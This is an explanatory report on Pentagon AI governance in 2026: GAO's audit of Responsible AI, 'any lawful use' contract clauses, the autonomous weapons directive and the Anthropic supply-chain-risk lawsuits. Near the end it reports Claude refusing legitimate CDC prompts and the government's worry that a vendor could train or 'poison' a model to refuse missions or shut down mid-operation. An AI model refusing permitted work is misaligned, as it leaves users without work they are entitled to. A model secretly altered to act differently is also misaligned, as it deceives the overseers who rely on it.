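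Good evidence suggests that the older documents are still in use. In October 2026 GAO treated the principles and the Pathway as the basis of the department's program, and the CDAO was still tracking progress on the Pathway three months after Hegseth signed the memorandum. The CDAO's policy branch was using "sandboxes", joint efforts with other agencies that compare real AI uses with existing policy to find gaps and safety problems. That work could lead to a rewrite, but none is publicly known.

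Equity is the principle whose future is most in doubt. The Secretary's speech did not amend the signed policy, but officials now know what he thinks of the principle. Equity also covers unintended biases that have nothing to do with politics. For example, a recognition system trained mostly on desert photographs may miss tanks in snow, and troops would want someone to check for that. Testing for political slant with paired prompts is also bias testing, so some of this work could continue under the name of objectivity. Checks for problems like the missed tanks could move to the principle of reliability.

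The Secretary's memorandum presumably overrides any older guidance that conflicts with it. The older principles still apply to matters the memorandum doesn't address, such as human responsibility and the ability to switch a system off. Congress also limits what the CDAO can drop, because the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 calls for a framework on ethical principles for AI.

### What GAO examined in 2026

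GAO's 14 October 2026 review is the most detailed public account of how the program was working. The Senate Armed Services Committee requested it in a 2024 report on the defense authorization bill, so it began as a study of Responsible AI, not of Hegseth's strategy. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), the audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026. GAO spoke to officials, reviewed department documents and surveyed ten components about one AI use each.

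Bot Mutiny lists the ten organizations as the department's five military services, two intelligence agencies (the Defense Intelligence Agency and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency), the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and the special operations and cyber commands. Their uses included automatic target recognition and agentic AI. The department had reported 378 AI uses by February 2026, but according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases*, officials were still collecting information and thought the real number was probably higher.

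Ten uses out of 378 is under 3 percent, and GAO cautioned that the results do not represent the whole department. The components answered between 12 June and 14 August 2025, about five months before the strategy, although GAO's summaries of the individual uses include information up to March 2026. The answers were mixed:

- All ten had taken at least one step on governance, the first of the Responsible AI tenets.
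- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had taken steps to establish oversight activities.
- Six had identified operational risks from their system, and four had not.
- Seven expected to monitor the system's outputs continuously after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would.
- Four reported that no requirements for their system matched the Responsible AI tenets.

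The components evidently found it easier to set up committees than to identify risks. The four without matching requirements may still have tested their systems well under ordinary engineering rules. But if a contract doesn't require, say, a record of the data behind a model, the department may have to pay extra to get one later.

Some of the difficulties were practical. The Marine Corps told GAO that Responsible AI tools were not available in its classified environment, where some of the most sensitive systems run. The Air Force complained that companies disclosed too little about the data, algorithms or characteristics of their proprietary models. That problem grows as the department buys more frontier models, whose developers treat those details as trade secrets.

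### A plan behind schedule, and a council that stopped meeting

CDAO records from April 2026 listed 29 of the Pathway's 64 lines of effort as incomplete, so the department had finished 35, or about 55 percent, in almost four years. Bureaucracy Times' *Pentagon Pushes Battlefield AI While Oversight Plan Falls Behind Its Own Targets* (2026) compares this with the targets in the department's management plan, which were 56 percent by the end of fiscal year 2024, 76 percent by 2025 and 84 percent by 2026.

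The first target works out to 36 lines. In April 2026, a year and a half after the deadline, the department had finished 35. To reach the 2026 target, it would have had to finish another 19 by the end of September.

The CDAO counted finished tasks but had no metrics for Responsible AI itself, according to Bureaucracy Times. Even a completed list would not show that the program worked, because an office can publish a toolkit and mark the task complete even if nobody uses it to fix a system.

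The Responsible AI Working Council, the forum where components are supposed to solve such problems together, did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including a toolkit for generative AI and a government-wide effort on AI risk. Officials from four components told GAO they had run into problems during those months that "would have benefited from collaboration". The Joint Staff had trouble coordinating work on the Pathway, and the Air Force struggled to learn from others while it built its own governance structure.

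The council has met again since, but it has no charter that sets its members' duties or how often they meet. GAO warned that the council "is at risk of lapsing again".

Staffing may be the harder problem. A 2023 memorandum authorized ten positions for the Responsible AI Division, including an AI ethicist, but in February 2026 only three were filled. Officials told GAO that the CDAO was unlikely to fill the rest while it restructured after it began reporting to Under Secretary Michael. Andrew Mapes told Federal News Network that the same reorganization let the office "move much more quickly". Both accounts can be true if the office put its people into delivery and left the Responsible AI posts empty.

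A hiring freeze may also have contributed to the seven vacancies. Army Times' *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (2026) quotes Hegseth's order of 28 February 2025 that "no vacant civilian position may be filled" without his approval. The department cut about 78,000 civilian positions that year, or roughly a tenth. No public source attributes the vacancies to the freeze, and it is not known how many of the ten posts the division had ever filled.

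### Recommendations, and how much came before the strategy

GAO recommended that the CDAO give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed with both recommendations by email, and GAO lists them as open, with no completion date. GAO also suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out older recommendations on AI collaboration and the AI workforce, which were still open in May 2026.

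Most of the failures in the report came before the strategy. The council stopped meeting under the Biden administration and stayed idle for about seven months under Hegseth, but it had resumed meeting before he signed the memorandum. By then, the department had also missed its 2024 and 2025 targets for the Pathway, unless the CDAO later reopened finished tasks. The reorganization that delayed hiring began in August 2025.

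The figures for staffing and the Pathway come from one and three months after the strategy, too early to show much of its effect. GAO surveyed components in the summer of 2025, before the strategy came out, so their answers can't show any effect. The department's agreement in October 2026 is some evidence about the period since. The department promised a charter and more attention to staffing, which would be odd if it had quietly abandoned the program, though an email commits it to very little.

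Earlier audits found similar weaknesses. FEDweek reported that GAO had complained about the lack of department-wide guidance on acquiring AI. In December 2023, GAO found that the department could not fully identify its AI workforce. The department planned to label AI jobs in its personnel system by September 2026, which would make it easier for leaders to tell how many specialists they lack, but it said it needed more money. As of September 2025, it had not updated GAO.

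In another audit, on AI purchasing, defense officials told GAO that they were not prepared to collect lessons from these purchases because department policy did not require it. Useful lessons would include which contract terms secured data rights or adequate tests. A record of these lessons would help buyers avoid repeating colleagues' mistakes, especially when they must move quickly.

### Did Responsible AI slow the department down?

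Hegseth's complaint about ideology is reasonable when applied to a model. Trump's order cites an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures. Military analysts need correct answers to factual questions, and a politically slanted error in a widely used model could mislead thousands of people in the same way.

Hegseth's complaint is much weaker when applied to the department's own principles. None of the five directs developers to slant answers, and the one he singled out is that staff should reduce bias. His memorandum includes no example of a military system that the principles made less accurate.

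The complaint about delay has more support. In *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, Annett and Giordano report Michael's view that the department has historically deployed too little AI. Responsible AI was supposed to help the department deploy more, but after nearly four years its managers had an unfinished 64-part plan and no measure of whether troops trusted AI more than before. The Secretary could fairly question what the department had gained.

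But several of the difficulties that components described to GAO came from too little help rather than too many rules. The Air Force wanted other components' practices but could not get them, and the Marines lacked tools on their classified systems. CDAO officials also said the Responsible AI Division's job was to speed up adoption by building trust through tests and monitoring and by "streamlining policy/regulatory barriers". As described, that job is close to what Hegseth wants from the whole office.

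GAO argues, as Hicks did, that responsible practice lets troops adopt AI quickly and with confidence. Its survey does not test this, because it did not examine whether systems with better safeguards reached users faster. GenAI.mil gained more than a million users while the division was mostly empty, which seems to count against the claim, but trust matters much more when AI recommends a target than when it drafts a letter.

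The department could find out who is right by tracking similar combat systems with and without early Responsible AI work. It would need to record how long each system took to reach regular use and whether troops kept using it after its first serious mistake.

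## What does an "any lawful use" clause permit?

An "any lawful use" clause lets the department use an AI service for any purpose the law allows, even one that the vendor's usage policy forbids. The Constitution, acts of Congress, treaties and the law of armed conflict still apply. But some of the best-known limits on military AI, including the rules for autonomous weapons, exist only in department policy, which the department can change without asking Congress or the vendor.

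### How the clause overrides a usage policy

A company that sells access to an AI model normally makes its usage policy part of the contract. The customer might agree not to design weapons with the model, or not to track people without their consent. If the customer breaks the policy, the company can suspend the service or end the contract. Many companies also enforce their policies by training the model to refuse certain requests and by running classifiers, separate programs that scan prompts and answers for forbidden uses.

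Contracts often rank their terms so that one prevails when two conflict. If an "any lawful use" clause ranks above the vendor's usage policy, the policy's ban on weapons work no longer binds the department, as long as the work is legal. The clause does not change the software, so a model trained to refuse to plan an airstrike will probably keep refusing until somebody retrains it. The two sides therefore have to negotiate separately over who controls the training and the classifiers.

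The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment had until 8 July 2026 to put standard wording into every contract for AI services, but no standard text is publicly known. After Hegseth's January speech, a legal commentary on LexBlog described the wording as "not yet publicly released". Two days before the July deadline, Warren (2026) complained in a letter to Hegseth that the department had given no details of its latest AI contracts, except that they allowed "lawful operational use" on classified systems. The department's buyers may well have an unpublished standard text.

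The General Services Administration (GSA), a civilian agency, has been more open about its own version. On 6 March it proposed a clause that would have taken precedence over all other contract terms on AI, including commercial licenses, as another commentary on LexBlog explains. The clause would have given the government the right to use an AI system for any "lawful Government purpose". According to JD Supra's *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI*, contractors would also have had to make sure that their AI suppliers agreed to this, including any company whose model they built on.

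GSA dropped the broad license in June, after industry objected. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) describes the replacement, which limits the government's use to the purposes and scope of work in each contract. The new clause applies only when a language model processes government data, and it exempts models built into common products such as word processors.

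An agency might buy a model to translate visa forms and later want to use it to screen applicants' social media. The March draft would have allowed this if the screening was legal, but the June draft would require the agency to add the new work to the contract, and the vendor could refuse. Public comment closed on 3 August, according to the National Law Review, and no final version is publicly known. The department has not publicly made a similar change.

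### The agreements with OpenAI and seven other companies

OpenAI has published the most detailed public wording of a military "lawful use" agreement. It reached the deal with the department on 27 February 2026 for work on classified systems, shortly after its rival Anthropic had refused such terms. *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) quotes part of the contract, which lets the department use the system "for all lawful purposes", consistent with the law, "operational requirements" and "well-established safety and oversight protocols". The published extract does not identify those protocols.

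OpenAI lists three red lines that it believes the deal protects:

- no mass domestic surveillance;
- no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons;
- no high-stakes automated decisions, such as a "social credit" system that scores citizens.

In the published extract, these restrictions are not absolute. OpenAI relies on contract wording, existing law and technical control. The model runs only in the cloud, so the department doesn't get a copy to install on its equipment in the field. OpenAI runs and updates the classifiers, and its security-cleared engineers and safety researchers stay involved. The company can end the contract if the department breaks it.

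Critics doubted this was enough. As Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* recounts, Hegseth had just refused to concede the same points to Anthropic, so observers suspected that OpenAI had accepted weaker safeguards. On 2 March OpenAI announced extra wording on surveillance and reported a promise that the department's intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use its services without a new agreement. According to The Intercept (2026), OpenAI's "muddled messaging" that week only raised more questions. The suspicion was fair for the February text. The March wording is considerably stronger on surveillance, but OpenAI announced no equivalent change for weapons.

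On 1 May the department announced a larger group of agreements for its classified networks. Its morning release listed seven companies: SpaceX (which now includes xAI), OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (Washington Times, 2026). The department added Oracle a few hours later, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI on its classified networks* (2026), so some accounts give seven companies and others eight.

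Only some of the eight companies are rival model developers. Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle run large cloud services, and NVIDIA is best known for its chips. As Warren pointed out, Reflection, a startup backed by NVIDIA, had not yet publicly released a model. On 1 May, some companies already had contracts, while others were still settling the details. The department did not announce what it would pay or when the models would be available.

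Under Secretary Michael said the group included open-source providers, "a new effort" for the department. The developer of an open model publishes it, so the department can run and retrain it on its own computers. The developer can still attach license terms but has no classifiers in place and no way to switch the model off. An open model would therefore lack the technical half of OpenAI's safeguards, which makes the contract wording more important.

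OpenAI asked the department to offer its terms to every AI company. It is not publicly known whether the other seven companies have the same restrictions. Warren asked Hegseth for the full text of all eight agreements and asked whether they were identical.

### What the law still forbids

The word "lawful" covers some limits that are much stronger than others. The table lists the main limits on surveillance and weapons and who can change them.

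| Limit | What it restricts | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches and seizures | Courts interpret it, and only a constitutional amendment can alter it |
| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 | Wiretaps and similar surveillance for foreign intelligence | Congress |
| Posse Comitatus Act | Use of the military to enforce domestic law | Congress |
| Law of armed conflict, including treaties | Attacks on civilians, and attacks that would harm civilians out of proportion to the military gain | States together, through treaties and custom |
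| Executive Order 12333 | How intelligence agencies collect and keep information about Americans | The president |
| Directive 3000.09 | How the department develops and uses autonomous weapons | The department |

The first four bind the department regardless of what a vendor agrees to. If a commander uses a model to plan an attack on a hospital full of patients, the "any lawful use" clause is no defense. The last two are weaker because the executive branch can change them on its own.

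The clause also doesn't specify who decides whether a use is lawful. The Council on Foreign Relations asks whether it should be the AI laboratory, the executive branch, the courts or Congress. In practice, the department's own lawyers decide first. In secret work, theirs may be the only opinion, because people who don't know that an agency has analyzed their records are unlikely to be able to sue over it. A vendor could object to a doubtful case under a usage policy, but the clause lets the department go ahead on its own lawyers' reading.

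### Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons

The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) classes a weapon as autonomous if, once switched on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The first version of the directive was signed in November 2012, and the latest public version took effect on 25 January 2023.

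The directive requires both kinds of weapon to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Department of War's summary of the directive adds that a weapon must have performed well under realistic conditions, and that any AI in it must follow the department's ethical principles and Responsible AI Pathway. An office that wants to develop an autonomous weapon must pass a demanding review by senior officials, unless the weapon is exempt, as cyber weapons are.

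The directive does not ban autonomous weapons, though many people believe it does. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the 2023 revision, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). It also does not require a person to approve every attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the revision, noted that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in the department's policy. The revision kept the older wording about human judgment.

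A department official added to the confusion by claiming in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* that, under the directive, a human operator "has always been in the loop when using autonomous capabilities". That may describe how the department uses its weapons, but the directive's rule is less strict.

Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive never establishes what level of judgment is "appropriate" or who decides. American diplomats had defended the vagueness in 2016, arguing that the right level depends on the circumstances. That is reasonable, since a ship's crew may have seconds to stop an incoming missile, while officers planning a strike on a building may have hours to study it. But a standard that varies with the circumstances is hard for outsiders to enforce, including a vendor that relies on it in a contract.

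The text may soon change. In a national security memorandum of 5 June 2026, Trump ordered the department to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year, according to Crowell & Moring. No revised version is publicly known as of early December, so the 2023 text is apparently still in force.

Senator Ruben Gallego is worried about a hasty rewrite. A week after the order, he wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks if the rewrite shortened tests or limited human judgment (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz told NOTUS that he was less concerned because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons.

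### Example: buying data about Americans

Suppose an office in the department buys a year of location records from ten million phones in the United States. Data brokers sell such records, which they collect from ordinary apps. Even if the records omit names, a phone that is at one house every night and one workplace every weekday can usually be traced to its owner.

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company. It did not decide whether the government may buy similar records from a willing seller. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 mainly governs methods such as wiretaps. The department's lawyers can therefore argue that the purchase is lawful and that an "any lawful use" clause with no further restrictions lets a model analyze the records. According to Warren's letter,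 the department regularly acquires large commercial datasets that include Americans' personal data.

AI greatly reduces the labor needed to analyze people's data, a change the law mostly doesn't account for. In an example with invented numbers, an analyst who studied 50 phones a day would need about 900 working years to get through all ten million. If a model took five seconds per phone, a thousand copies of it would finish in about 14 hours. The office could then find out which phones had been at a protest and where their owners live. Until recently, the cost of labor kept most people from being scrutinized this way, even where the law allowed it.

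OpenAI's February wording would have helped only a little. It barred "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information", but an official could argue that records anyone can buy are not private, or that a written plan is a constraint. The March addition closes most of that gap. It prohibits "deliberate tracking, surveillance, or monitoring" of Americans and expressly covers personal data the department buys, so tracing the protesters would break the contract.

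It is still unclear whether some uses are allowed, because the wording bars only "deliberate" monitoring. If the office searched the same ten million phones for people who had met a foreign spy, it could argue that its target was the spy and that the Americans in the data were incidental. Warren asked Hegseth whether the eight agreements allow "incidental, non-targeted surveillance". The limit also applies only to OpenAI's services. Unless the other companies have similar terms, the office could use another company's model for work that OpenAI's contract forbids.

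### Example: a weapon that chooses its targets

Suppose a drone circles over a ten-kilometer square for up to an hour and attacks anything it recognizes as a mobile missile launcher. A commander has chosen the area, the hour and the type of target, but nobody approves the individual launcher. The drone is an autonomous weapon under the directive because its software selects what to hit.

No US law prohibits such weapons in warfare, as Warren acknowledged. The law of armed conflict does not require a person to approve each target either, but the people who plan an attack must distinguish military targets from civilian ones and take feasible precautions. Whether an attack is legal depends mostly on the place and on how often the drone makes mistakes. The commander could probably meet those duties with a well-tested drone in an empty desert, but the same attack would probably be illegal in a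 town where fuel trucks look like launchers.

The directive adds the senior review, the tests and the requirement for human judgment. Officials could conclude that choosing the area, time and type of target involves enough human judgment, so the existing policy might already permit this drone. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues that the directive does not currently authorize the military to deploy fully autonomous weapons for attack. No reports contradict that, but the department has not directly said it has none in use.

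It is also unclear where the semi-autonomous category ends. A swarm counts as semi-autonomous if it attacks a "particular formation of enemy tanks" that an operator has selected. In a Just Security example, aircraft spot the formation 20 minutes before the swarm arrives, and the tanks scatter in the meantime. The directive does not settle whether the swarm may then hunt them one by one. If the department reads "specific target group" loosely, it can avoid the senior review that an autonomous weapon would need.

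For some weapons, only policy keeps a person involved. The Altius, a drone made by the defense company Anduril, can reportedly carry out a whole mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator must still approve each attack. The department might be able to remove the human decision from weapons like this by changing a procedure and some software, without buying anything new.

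OpenAI's contract offers less protection here than its red line suggests. It prohibits the department from using the system to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only where law, regulation or department policy "requires human control". If none of those requires a person to approve each launcher, the prohibition may not apply to the drone.

OpenAI maintains that the contract locks in today's laws and policies, so loosening the directive later would not loosen the contract. The published extract only partly supports this. Its language on testing cites the directive by its 2023 date, but its sentence on human control refers to "Department policy" without a date. Unpublished parts of the contract may settle the point. Even if the contract does lock in the current standard, that standard does not require a human to approve each target.

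Limiting deployment to the cloud offers better protection. A drone that has lost its radio link needs a model on board, and OpenAI does not supply one. But a model in a data center could still pick targets and send them to a drone with a working link, so OpenAI goes too far in concluding that its models cannot power fully autonomous weapons. The model could also rank targets on a list that a tired officer approves in seconds. To stop either use, OpenAI would have to detect it through its staff and classifiers and then object.

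The directive has a similar gap because it regulates weapons, while AI is increasingly used in the planning software that supports them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* considers the kill chain itself as a weapon system, which would require a new definition of the term. If the department adopted one, the drone in this example and a cloud service that chose its targets would face the same review.

### Should vendors have a say?

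The best argument for the clause is that elected officials, rather than AI companies, should decide how the military uses AI. A company can also change its usage policy at any time, even during a war. If eight vendors have different policies, a planner who combines several of their models has to follow the strictest policy that applies. And if a vendor could halt its service during a lawful operation it disagreed with, troops might die. The defense official who spoke to NOTUS placed responsibility for lawful use with "the human operator and the chain of command". An officer who misuses a model can face a court-martial, a more serious sanction than having an account suspended by a vendor.

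This argument is persuasive where elected officials have made a decision, but elsewhere the clause leaves the choice to Hegseth, who is also unelected, and to lawyers whose opinions may stay secret. Congress has neither approved nor banned the drone over the desert, and it has not settled what the department may do with purchased location records. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand, a Democrat, told NOTUS that current law is not "keeping up with advancing AI technology". Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, expects policy to be outdated within six months of its adoption.

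Contract limits can fill the gap much faster. OpenAI and the department agreed on new surveillance terms within days, and those terms cover purchased data, which the law leaves largely unrestricted. The department is free to reject such limits and buy elsewhere, and Congress could overrule them by law, so they do not take power away from elected officials as the democratic argument suggests.

The same freedom makes contract limits fragile. A vendor that needs the revenue can give them up in the next negotiation, and the public can't hold either side to terms it has never seen. Although Horowitz has confidence in the military, he told NOTUS that Congress could make a difference by passing a law on the human role in decisions to use force. A statute would apply to every vendor's models, and the department could not revise it alone.

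## Why did the clause lead to a court fight with Anthropic?

Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude, refused to let the department use Claude for every lawful purpose. The department was free to end the contract and buy elsewhere, but Hegseth went further and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two separate laws. Such a designation is a formal finding that a supplier's product endangers government systems. In August 2026 a federal judge in California struck down one designation as illegal retaliation. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The remaining designation is enough to keep Claude out of the department's systems and contracts.

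### From a $200 million contract to an ultimatum

Judge Rita Lin's August ruling, the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), gives the fullest public account of the dispute. Defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The department cleared Anthropic for Top Secret work after 18 months of checks, and in July 2025 the CDAO awarded it a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

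Anthropic offered national security users a separate version of Claude, called Claude Gov, with a looser usage policy than that of its commercial product. By January 2026 they could use it for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. The policy still prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The argument over those two limits began before Hegseth's memorandum. In the fall of 2025, while the two sides were discussing the use of Claude on GenAI.mil, the department told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept these two. In January, Hegseth made the department's demand a rule for all AI contracts, which presumably left his negotiators less room to make an exception.

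Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Under Secretary Michael traded emails and draft wording from December to early March. Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He also argued that AI had made kinds of surveillance possible that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. He offered several times to help the department switch to another vendor.

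Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to an Anthropic executive, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but insisted that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February, writing that the company "cannot in good conscience" provide Claude on those terms.

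### The bans

Before the deadline, at 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, President Trump posted an order for every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving agencies such as the department six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation in a post and barred every company that does business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, the ban would stop a firm that sewed uniforms for the Army from using Claude to do its accounts.

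Michael wrote a four-page risk memorandum afterwards, on 2 March. Hegseth signed the formal determinations on 3 March, and Anthropic received notice the next day. On 5 or 6 March (accounts of the two rulings give different dates), the department's Chief Information Officer ordered every component to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days, or by early September.

Other agencies, including the Treasury, the State Department and the General Services Administration, moved faster and began cutting off Claude within days. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about working with it. Anthropic estimated that if the measures stayed in place, it would lose at least half of its defense-related revenue and several billion dollars of its total revenue for 2026.

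### Why there are two cases

Hegseth relied on two laws, and Congress sent challenges under them to different courts. Section 3252 of Title 10 dates from 2010, when Congress feared that globalized supply chains had exposed military networks to attack. A company can challenge a designation under it in an ordinary federal trial court. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 is broader. A company that receives notice of an exclusion under that law has 60 days to petition the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic filed a case in each court on 9 March.

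| | Section 3252 | 2018 act |
|---|---|---|
| Who can pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What they might do | Sabotage a national security system, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise subvert it | Sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, or otherwise manipulate it |
| Milder measures | Secretary must find that none is reasonably available and explain this to Congress | Secretary must find that none is reasonably available |
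| Notice to the company | The statute does not require it in advance | Required in advance, unless national security is urgent |
| Where a company sues | Federal district court | D.C. Circuit |
| Outcome | Against the government, 27 August 2026 | For the government, 25 September 2026 |

On 26 March, Judge Lin temporarily blocked the Section 3252 designation and both social media orders, but on 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while it considered the case. MeriTalk quoted the appeals court as weighing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judges managing how the military buys AI during a war. After the two rulings, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies again, but defense contractors could not use Claude on the department's contracts.

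### The department's worry about its supplier

The department's best argument is that it depends on an AI supplier even after delivery. A company that sells trucks has little influence over them once they are delivered. An AI company decides how its model behaves by training it, trains a new model for each release, and cannot fully explain the resulting behavior. If the company strongly objects to some missions, it could train the next version to refuse them, and the department might not find out until combat.

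Michael pointed to several incidents, including a meeting in December 2025. He recalled that Anthropic's leaders offered exceptions to their limits, but the department would have to call the company in real time to get one. Anthropic may have meant this as flexibility, but commanders would not want to depend on reaching a vendor by phone during an attack.

An Anthropic executive had also questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Challenge to Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Label* (2026) describes media reports in the court record that connected the episode to Palantir and the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January. Michael took the question as a sign that Anthropic might disable its software. But Anthropic suggested that the episode was a misunderstanding, and Amodei had told the department before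 the designation that the company did not object to that use.

The government's lawyers also cited the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), where Claude had refused some legitimate prompts in 2025. These refusals are good evidence that a vendor's safeguards can accidentally obstruct official work. But the CDC was using the commercial model, not Claude Gov, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

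In the technical part of his memorandum, Michael warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during an operation. Anthropic contradicted this with evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it cannot see the department's prompts, or access, alter or shut down a model once the department has deployed it. By late March Michael had stopped making the claim, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

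That fear is harder to dismiss, because no test can cover everything people will ask of a model. The department tests each new version before approving it and can decline an update it distrusts. But Hegseth's 30-day target leaves less time to find a hidden fault, so trust in the vendor matters more.

The worry also applies to every AI company. The government conceded to Judge Lin that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. OpenAI's service is cloud-only, which arguably gives it more power to interrupt an operation than Anthropic had. The department still accepted OpenAI's deal on the day of the ban, because it trusted OpenAI but not Anthropic.

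### Anthropic's claim of retaliation

Anthropic argued that the government had punished it for its opinions, which the First Amendment forbids even when the target is a contractor. Judge Lin agreed. Much of the evidence came from the government's own statements. Hegseth had accused the company of "sanctimonious rhetoric" and "corporate virtue-signaling". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown partly because Anthropic was acting in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press".

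The timing also supported Anthropic's case. The same usage limits had been in place for two years, and no one in the department had recorded a supply chain concern. The risk memorandum was dated one business day after Hegseth ordered the designation. On 4 March, the day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael emailed Amodei about a new contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

Lin also thought that the threat to use the Defense Production Act contradicted the designation, since it implied that Anthropic was essential to national security. That inference is weaker, because Claude could be both essential and risky. The more a military depends on a product, the more reason it has to fear the supplier. The email is harder to reconcile with the designation, because the department would be unlikely to sign a new contract with a company it expected to sabotage its systems. The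 government's lawyers argued that Anthropic might secretly alter the model whatever the contract allowed, so they could not consistently claim that a signed agreement would remove the danger.

Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its other claims. She read Section 3252 as a law against "covert acts or hacks, not overt, public positions regarding contract terms". Hegseth had asserted that milder measures were unavailable, but the record contained no discussion of them. The department's regulations assign the risk assessment to the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while he was negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar military contractors from all business with Anthropic.

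Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also said the department may choose its AI vendors and lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic. In her view, everything the government did beyond that was illegal.

### How the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result

Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's September opinion, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. Both had focused on unpredictability at the oral argument in May, when Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

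The majority relied on the wording of the 2018 act, which covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its function. Under the majority's reading, if Anthropic trained a future Claude to decline work on autonomous weapons, it would be manipulating the product and denying the department a function, even if it did so openly and for good reasons. Katsas wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". He gave little weight to the lack of a kill switch because the department has to keep updating its AI, and each update would include Anthropic's latest training.

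Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. The majority also accepted that Hegseth could cut ties with Anthropic completely instead of examining every use of Claude by every major contractor.

The majority agreed that Anthropic's advocacy on AI safety is constitutionally protected speech, but found that the company was excluded because of its "refusal to assent to a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not because of that advocacy. The majority also excused the lack of advance notice. The department sent its supporting materials on 19 March, Anthropic responded, and Hegseth rejected the response on 3 June. The judges reasoned that an earlier chance to respond would not have helped, since Anthropic had made its case and failed.

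Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it, such as "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so requires deliberate subversion and deceit. In her view, the act does not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She also said that the company that replaced Anthropic would have to "agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat".

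The text partly supports each side. In 2018 Congress wrote "any person" where the older law had "an adversary", which supports the majority's view of who can pose a risk. The phrase doesn't settle what that person has to do, and on that question Henderson's reading fits the rest of the list better. Frazier (2026) objects in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's own words point to different threats.

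The consequences also favor Henderson's reading. Nearly every AI company trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading nearly all of them manipulate their products. The Secretary would still have to find that the risk justifies exclusion, but courts defer heavily to such findings. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had backed Anthropic in court, calls the result "troubling" and warns of uncertainty for contractors.

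### Do the rulings conflict?

The two rulings do not conflict on the meaning of "supply chain risk", because the judges were interpreting different definitions. The D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower definition, in Section 3252. An honest company that openly insists on its terms could fall outside that definition but within the broader one in the 2018 act.

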